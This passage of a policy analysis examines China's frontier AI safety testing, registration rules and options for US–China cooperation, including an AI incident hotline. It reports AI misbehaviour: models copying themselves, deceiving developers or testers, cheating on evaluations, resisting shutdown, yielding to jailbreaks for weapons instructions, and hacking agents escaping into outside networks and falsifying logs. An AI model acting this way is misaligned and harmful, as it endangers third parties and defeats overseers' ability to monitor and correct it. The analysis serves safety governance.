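Since then, a state-backed laboratory has carried out much of the testing that was missing. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from Chinese, American and French companies. For each danger, the researchers considered where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it and what it could do. They defined a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" as an unacceptable outcome. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while one that crosses the red line should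 not be developed or deployed further until its makers have reduced the risk.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Copying itself to other machines | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Deceiving its developers or users | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
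| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line |
| Collusion between AI agents | Tested but not graded |

No model crossed a red line. But newer models tended to have worse safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion.

The laboratory tested 13 newer models for an update in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expanded the tests of autonomous hacking to 32 simulated environments. It also reports that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its additional training data was flawed. Among the remedies, one training method led to a reduction of up to 62 percent in how far other models could shift a model's opinions, but safety reminders gave only superficial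 protection against agents picking up bad habits from their own stored experience.

These studies use methods that Western testers would recognise, and the laboratory used software from Britain's AI Safety Institute to run some of its 2025 tests. But it tested models that were already available, so its findings could not have stopped their release. In Graylin and colleagues' report from Shanghai, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically influence regulators. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it may be judging competitors.

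Industry cooperates with CAICT, but CAICT protects the companies it tests. In 2025 it rated two of 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba as high-risk, partly because amateurs could use them to produce complete attack code. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT anonymised most of its results. Customers therefore cannot use these results to avoid the worst models, and a bad result does little damage to a company's reputation.

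### How outsiders rate Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, awarded the grades.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
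| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, but Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. The panel attributed the Chinese companies' framework ratings mostly to Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts. It called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

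The index partly measures openness and participation in Western schemes. A company can gain credit for reporting to the G7 or signing the EU's code of practice, which Chinese companies have less reason to do. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. These factors may lower Chinese companies' grades for information sharing, but they cannot explain why Chinese models are often easy to misuse.

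Direct tests of models give more mixed results. CAISI, the American government testing body, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but that it might resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) better than other Chinese open models. In December 2026 the American startup Gray Swan published tests of how often models cheat to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from the American company Nvidia. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, cheated 63 percent of the time. The seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the best American companies are clearly ahead even though American models in general are not.

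### What registration checks

China could use an existing procedure to require tests for dangerous abilities. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launching public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individuals' rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

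A national standard that took effect in November 2025 specifies the tests. Developers must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the standard's 31 risks and update it at least once a month. China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped to write. Some check whether a model will say that advocating human rights can threaten state power. The project's researchers also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures.

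Registration also covers consumer problems, such as unfair commercial treatment and unreliable services, so it is more than a censorship test. But Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities, conclude that current rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to add tests for dangerous abilities and require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. Since companies already submit their models for assessment, Beijing could make these changes without creating a new licensing system.

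The United States has the opposite weakness. It has no national registration comparable to China's, but two states have passed laws aimed directly at catastrophic risk. California's law covers AI help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control. Federal bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

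| Government practice | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch | Required for public services, mainly of content and security | No general federal requirement |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required by California since January 2026 and by New York from January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Required by national rules | No federal duty; 24 hours in California for imminent danger to life, 72 hours in New York |
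| Government testing | Spread across several bodies | One main agency, with $15 million a year |
| Restricting a model's release | Under discussion | Ordered in at least one case |

In the American case, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used an export-control directive, so the order does not show whether US officials were more worried about misuse or about China obtaining the model.

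### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Chinese government issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues define AI catastrophes as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and take the plan as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering such events.

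The plan matters because it places AI within a system that can mobilise officials and resources. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. TC260 has applied the same phases to generative AI. Its guidelines advise companies to automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and to review their response after an incident.

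But AI's place on the list does not show which disasters officials have in mind. The TC260 guidelines leave out loss of control, and monitoring a chatbot's answers would not detect a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the companies and agencies running large computing clusters should watch for such copying. They also recommend investigations that look for causes without punishing those involved, because people then report more honestly. This would be a big change for officials, who have often suffered for delivering bad news.

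The government has acted quickly against a smaller danger. When the agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, central regulators issued warnings and restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. One fear was that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or core production data. The restrictions slowed the adoption of a popular product that the AI Plus programme might otherwise have encouraged, but they also addressed a danger to the state's own data, which any government would want to prevent.

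### Holding back open models

Open-weight models are a harder test of China's priorities because its companies gain a lot from releasing them and cannot take them back. One company has accepted a short delay for safety reasons. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding software flaws, as Cornelißen reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Z.ai said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, and it published the weights two weeks later.

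In November, Z.ai and the research group Concordia AI proposed rules for open-weight releases. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Selected security partners test the model first, other users then get access through the company's servers, and the weights are released last. They recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line.

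They also argue that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but it can do neither once people have the weights. Developers should therefore test what a skilled attacker could make of a model by retraining it. One of the most durable protections is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, although a user can still supply the missing information later.

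GLM-5.3 falls short of this advice. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But Tse and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Two weeks of extra work could give defenders a head start, but probably could not make the published weights safe.

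The state may go further and limit the release of the most advanced models. The internet regulator and the planning commission have sent officials to laboratories to discuss this, according to Delo. Kristy Loke, writing in Graylin and colleagues' report, considers a blanket ban unlikely and expects Beijing to continue exploring risk levels and testing before release.

The details of any restriction would help to show whether Beijing feared misuse or, as Rebecca Arcesati cautioned in DigiChina's forum, wanted to stop know-how leaking abroad. Officials who feared misuse would let companies release advanced models that passed tests for dangerous abilities, so holding back the best models whatever the tests showed would suggest a wish to guard know-how.

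### Is China sincere?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubts that Chinese practice matches the diplomacy, arguing that Beijing regulates AI mainly to control information. He cites a 2025 test in which China Media Project researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. The trick they used had been tried on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. Colville asked why a country so devoted to regulating AI had left such a basic fault in place.

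Elmgren, Singer and Guest were more hopeful in an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers. They saw "closer convergence" between the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations and British and American ones, as Zhang and colleagues quote them. Triolo goes further, arguing that China's growing network of testing institutions does much of what a single institute does elsewhere.

The evidence supports much of Colville's description. Political content comes first in the registration standard, and weak safeguards have persisted. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that one fixed piece of text could repeatedly get harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. Openness explains only some of this weakness, since Qwen3-Max is a closed model that Alibaba could have repaired at any time.

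Colville's claim that Xi's support for open source made a reversal impossible is less convincing, because Z.ai has since delayed a release and officials are discussing limits. Weak safeguards also don't prove that China's concern is insincere, since American companies would fail the same test. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic did so in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

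Chinese researchers now test for most of the dangers that worry their Western colleagues, as the hopeful case holds. That case is weaker for companies and regulators. People at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Those rules do not yet require tests for the worst dangers. The state gives up little when researchers publish a study of other companies' models. It would give up much more by requiring Alibaba or DeepSeek to delay a model because of such a study, and there is no public record of Beijing having done so.

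Beijing may be unable to run tests for dangerous abilities yet, as well as unwilling to impose the cost. Delo reports that some Chinese agencies lack the technical skill to assess advanced models, while many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to those models. Beijing's inaction is therefore not necessarily more revealing than Washington's, even though the Chinese government does not need to get a bill through a divided legislature. If capacity is the main obstacle, Chinese regulators will probably begin requiring these tests once they have the staff and computing power to check the results.

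## What does this imply for governments and researchers who want to engage China?

If Chinese regulators lack the skills to test advanced models, foreign specialists can help by explaining how they test their own. Accepting this help would require much less of Beijing than slowing AI development, and Chinese officials are less likely to mistake the offer for an attempt at containment. Other proposals would require more or have weaker evidence behind them.

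| What drives China's position | Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China accepts a commitment more easily when it already wants most of what the commitment requires | Start with measures that protect China whatever other countries do, such as securing AI agents | Fairly strong: mercury and clean air, though no AI agreement has tested it |
| China's denials are hard to sustain when foreigners can measure the problem | Publish test results that Chinese laboratories can reproduce | Moderate: mainly one case, CFC-11 |
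| Officials hide problems for which they expect blame | Make it less costly to report an AI incident | Moderate: SARS and COVID-19, neither involving AI |
| Beijing suspects that safety rules are a form of containment | Keep safety talks apart from disputes over chips and tariffs | Mixed: chips derailed talks in 2024 but not in 2026 |
| Experts supply ideas, but leaders decide what to give up | Keep talking to experts without expecting them to deliver concessions | Moderate: leaders have repeated experts' wording more often than they have adopted costly proposals |
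| China wants standing among developing countries | Add model testing to the AI training that poorer countries receive | Weak: plausible but untried |
| A joint pause would preserve the American lead | Discuss a ceiling on capability before a pause | Weak: no American president has offered either |

### Four ways to engage

Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would require the least of either government. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes that each country reduce AI risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and use talks to improve that work. The two would exchange warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities. American researchers have worked on technical safety for longer, while Chinese officials have more experience registering and testing models. Each government would also learn how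 the other handles risks, so neither would have to assume that the other was ignoring them.

Sheehan's approach does not require trust. An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk very seriously, but Sheehan thinks detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has really thought about it. However, the person who understands the risk may have no power over Alibaba or DeepSeek, and two governments could both understand the danger and race anyway. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

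Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, without limiting their forces or technology. War on the Rocks (2026) recommends judging the new US–China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two governments agreed on ways to avoid crises at sea. They added nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987 and extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013.

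Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document. Diplomats can also come to treat the negotiations as an end in themselves. The Cold War showed that rivals can keep a channel open for decades, but it is unclear how many crises this prevented.

The most ambitious approach is a binding treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan in stages. Governments would begin by tracking AI chips and funding verification research. The United States and China would then lead negotiations to ban training above a fixed threshold, monitor how companies make and use chips, and restrict some research. In the last stage, an executive council and national institutions would carry out the agreement.

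Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". War on the Rocks gives several reasons. The great powers have little appetite for new treaties, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. AI has so many civilian uses that cheating would be hard to detect, and no government knows how much military advantage it would give up.

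Beijing would also dislike the inspections, though it should find a fixed threshold easier to accept than a pause. The early research on verification would be useful even if the treaty never followed, because one of China's reasons to refuse is fear that the United States would cheat.

Working through the UN would give China the forum it prefers and include countries that use powerful models without building them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest borrowing from existing institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientific assessments inform policy, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which helps police share evidence across borders. The convention is an awkward model because China has not joined it.

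Since most UN members want capacity-building more than safety rules, foreign governments could add model testing to the training on offer. A country that received a powerful open model would also have people who could find the model's faults. China could support this without giving anything up, so its support would reveal little about its concern for safety.

Sheehan's approach and confidence-building measures are the best places to start, because both governments have already agreed to talks of roughly this kind. Research on verification should continue alongside them. If a serious accident made leaders willing to accept limits, they would need a way to check compliance, which takes years to develop.

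### Does an appeal to self-interest invite bargaining?

Sheehan wants Washington to walk away if Chinese officials offer to work on AI safety only in return for chips. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that regards it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. But if foreigners keep telling Beijing how much the world needs its cooperation, they also show it how much bargaining power it has. Kastner and colleagues would expect a country in this position to hold out for concessions, as China did over the ozone treaty.

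China is more likely to bargain over limits on open models than over the security of its AI agents. If it tests the agents in its hospitals, the hospitals become safer even if no American company does the same, so a threat not to test them would mainly hurt China. Self-interest may therefore be enough to make China secure its agents. When a Chinese company withholds the weights of a dangerous model, it loses customers, while foreigners share the protection with Chinese people. Beijing therefore has good reason to ask for something in return, and self-interest alone probably won't make it limit open models.

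The ozone case also suggests that paying China to cooperate can work, since its compliance there has lasted longer than in the other cases. But officials could count closed factories, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air. Nobody can measure how hard a laboratory looks for deception in its own models, so a government that paid for such effort might get only paperwork. If the two countries bargain over AI safety, they should trade actions both can observe, such as delaying the release of a model's weights.

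### What can rivals safely share?

The United States faced a similar question about nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a warhead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that this was possible because both countries gained from avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

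RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) stresses that American and Soviet specialists already had a history of contact. The lack of such a history impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

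If AI becomes safer, a military may trust it more and use it for more dangerous tasks. Safety research can also make models more capable. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips. RAND considers it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical methods.

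Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking four questions about any joint project. Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities generally? Could it help a rival catch up or pull ahead? Could it expose sensitive information? And could it give a participant the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They apply these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Lower risk | Higher risk |
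|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming a claim about a model, such as how much computing power its training used | Methods that require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips or data centres |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for protecting model weights | Detailed practices that touch on national security |
| Infrastructure | Open software for running tests | Shared computing clusters, which someone could use to build harmful systems |
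| Evaluations | Checking whether tests are reliable; tests for false or biased answers | Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability to hack or help make weapons |

Overall, they judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. This is a structured expert judgement, and nobody has tested it by running such projects. Verification research is also risky, because an inspector who confirms how many chips a data centre holds may also learn about its security.

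Sheehan is keener on exchanging tests for dangerous abilities, which he considers among the most valuable things the two countries could share. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it, though this is only a rough guide because nobody can measure safety that precisely. As a practical compromise, governments could tell each other which abilities they test for and share the software that runs the tests, but withhold the most effective techniques for eliciting those abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used British testing software.

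### Where Chinese and American thinking overlaps

Siddiqui and colleagues compared Chinese and American documents and found the strongest agreement on fairly mild subjects: making AI systems reliable, telling users more about them, consulting a wide range of people, and using AI itself to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on cybersecurity, watermarking and adversarial testing, and weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information. The weak agreement on disclosure is a bad sign for an incident channel, though the documents date from 2024 or earlier.

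Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a different forum for each subject. Governments would discuss models' national-security risks and how to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and industry groups would handle the labelling of AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas such as model registration.

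They also caution that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Agreement in written documents may not last, either. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out.

Scientists have reached agreement on harder subjects. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a shared list of priorities for safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao helped steer the work. The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open models, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

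Specialists have evidently agreed on what to study despite the rivalry. But a research agenda does not oblige any company to change a product, and the contributors acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

### How an AI incident channel could work

Suppose an American company is testing its AI agents' hacking skills, and some of them escape and enter the network of a Chinese hospital group. The news might emerge as it did in two real incidents. In one, in July 2026, the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to detect the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). In the other, agents entered an Australian government health system in June, OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government heard in September, according to Channel 4 News'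 *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026).

The government whose company caused an incident may therefore be the last to know. If governments could use the channel only to report incidents their own companies caused, it would have been useless in the early stages of both cases. Chinese officials also need to be able to ask whether the agents in the hospital network are American, even before the US government has anything to report.

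The governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defines one as an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. This definition is too broad for a hotline, since it could include a biased loan decision. It is also too narrow, because it could exclude a case in which someone removed AI agents from a hospital network before they did any damage.

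Experts who spoke to VOA suggested more specific triggers. Paul Triolo proposed unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. The two governments could report both kinds of event immediately when they affect critical networks, and discuss lesser cases and near misses at regular meetings. With a list of events, they would also not need to argue over whether the technology is "AI" or "super intelligence".

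In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian describes an "expertise-authority gap" that makes it harder to choose who answers: companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. She suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later.

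Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier dialogue, while China's science, planning, internet and industry bodies had supporting roles. Trade and finance officials lead the present talks, so the earlier list of participants does not settle which agencies to engage.

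One option is for technical staff at CAISI, the American testing body, and at the Cyberspace Administration of China to respond first. CAISI has experience testing models, and the Chinese regulator can give orders to companies. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has useful contacts abroad but no such power. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

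Companies also need to be part of the system, because they may be the only ones who can identify and stop their agents. Lim and Kok list the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt the alert system. Zhang and colleagues point out that six large American developers have already agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and other companies could join or set up a similar one.

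The Chinese and American governments cannot share information that their companies do not report to them. China has reporting rules for AI, and RAND thinks American officials could learn from its experience with them. But Chinese guidelines on AI emergencies omit loss of control, and the United States has no federal reporting requirement. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

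The first message in the hospital case could be short. It should state when the intrusion began, which systems the agents have reached, whether they are still active and how the hospital can recognise and block them. It does not need to include the model's weights or details of the company's tests.

A bare assurance that the intrusion was accidental would help much less, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Suppose Chinese officials consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect Washington to claim an accident 90% of the time after a real accident and 60% of the time after an attack. The claim would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%. If the message also helped the hospital expel the agents, an attacker would be more reluctant to send it. If that reluctance cut the 60% to 10%, the message would lower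 the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack to 10%.

Even an honest message may be wrong. The agents that entered Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Early notices should therefore separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect.

Both sides would have reasons to stay silent. The American company might fear lawsuits and lost customers, and Washington might not want to reveal what its companies' hacking agents can do. If the roles were reversed, a Chinese official might fear punishment, and Beijing might expect Washington to use the admission to justify sanctions. A notice could also reveal a software flaw that the other government might exploit before anyone fixed it.

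The earlier calculation for epidemics, with blame B, concealment penalty F and chance of exposure p, also shows how to make reporting more attractive. If a prompt report brings only a fraction r of the blame, hiding the incident looks better when

p·(B + F) < r·B, or equivalently p < r·B / (B + F).

If the added penalty for concealing an incident is half the blame for the incident itself, officials are better off hiding it when the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. Halving the blame for a prompt report would lower that threshold to one-third, and so would raising the concealment penalty to twice the original blame. Foreign governments cannot set penalties for Chinese officials, but they can control how much they blame a country that reports promptly.

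The two governments could agree in advance that a notice is not an admission of fault, that both will keep it confidential for a fixed period, and that neither will use it as grounds for sanctions. Equal duties would also help, as they did with the 2015 promise on cyber theft. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity her first principle for cooperation and includes exchanging incident reports in it.

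The protection should cover the act of reporting an incident but not the carelessness that caused it, or companies could escape responsibility by filing a notice. Sensitive information also needs protection, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on it.

The channel may not exist yet. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent did not say whether it was operating when he described the plans on 10 November. A practice exercise based on the Hugging Face case would be an easy way to find out whether the right people answer.

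### How should foreigners present the risks?

American executives' warnings of human extinction are a poor way to begin engaging China. Channel 4 News reports that people in China often see these warnings as self-serving and as an attempt to hold the country back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic strengthened that impression when he paired his latest warning with a plea to keep restricting chip sales to China.

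Risks that Chinese institutions already recognise are a better starting point than an American theory of superintelligence. TC260's 2026 framework, for example, covers models that resist shutdown or deceive testers. A foreign researcher can ask Chinese colleagues how they would test for such behaviour, and so discuss loss of control without first requiring them to accept that theory.

Xiao would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, especially in cyberattacks and biology. She suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. These lists would be much easier to apply to criminals than to the governments' own hackers.

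Xiao considers AI's effects on children and jobs the least sensitive subjects, and so the easiest way to show goodwill. But each country can deal with these problems on its own, so success there might not lead to cooperation on more dangerous ones.

Evidence is more persuasive if Chinese researchers can check it. Foreign testers who find a fault in an open-weight model can give a Chinese laboratory their method so it can repeat the test on the same weights. Testers should also attribute the fault as precisely as possible. If the finding is about one company's model, Beijing can act as the enforcer, as it did over CFC-11. Accusing "Chinese AI" in general gives officials a reason to deny the problem. Testers should share dangerous details privately first, since publishing them would also help criminals.

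When either country doesn't share its evidence, distrust can grow on both sides. Xiao recalls that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Without a test that specialists in both countries could repeat, Americans could dismiss the report as political, just as Chinese officials can dismiss American findings about Kimi or DeepSeek.

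Foreign governments and researchers can also cite Chinese research, such as Fudan University's work on agents that disguise misconduct, and invite the researchers to write with them. This makes it harder to dismiss a risk as a foreign invention. But there is no good evidence that it changes official decisions, and a Chinese scholar who seems to speak for foreigners could lose influence at home.

Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, to keep safety separate from trade. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite November's chip rule, so talks can evidently happen without such restraint, though restraint might make them franker. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda for the dialogue, which lets the United States propose most of the subjects.

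Complete separation from the trade talks would lose the involvement of a vice premier who can give orders to several ministries. The regular technical working group that Xiao proposes, with its own calendar, might work better. It could report to the senior officials but keep meeting when they quarrel over tariffs.

### What can unofficial talks achieve?

Unofficial experts from different countries meet in Track II dialogues, and officials join them in Track 1.5 dialogues. China and the United States held the third round of one Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

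The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series for scientists, have produced some of the most specific joint statements. Siddiqui and colleagues describe one from Ditchley, England, that called for coordinated action and one from Beijing that set "red lines" against AI that copies itself autonomously or deceives regulators. Participants at a later meeting in Venice discussed research on verification.

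Official Chinese documents later took up similar subjects. TC260's first framework, published in September 2024, warned that AI might copy itself, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory now tests for this. But Chinese scholars had been writing about self-improving AI since at least 2021, and some of the people who attend such dialogues also advise the government. The dialogues may have influenced policy, or only given these experts another place to express views they already held.

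Scientists who accept invitations to discuss catastrophic risk are probably worried about it already, so their views are weak evidence of what the industry ministry or the army thinks. Xiao herself thinks that the main obstacles to cooperation are political, and that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions. If so, more meetings of the same kind will not be enough to produce an agreement.

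The better argument for Track II is that earlier contact between specialists made later cooperation on the nuclear safety devices possible. Chinese and American scientists still have substantial contact. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, but Xiao reports that chances to meet have become increasingly limited. She wants online platforms or meetings in third countries where researchers can disagree openly without worrying about trouble travelling later.

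Organisers could make these talks more useful by inviting people who are not already convinced, including company engineers and staff from the ministries that promote AI. They could also produce things officials can use, such as a one-page form for reporting an escaped agent, and have specialists from both countries try it out in an exercise. Such a form would probably do more for the incident channel than another statement of shared concern.
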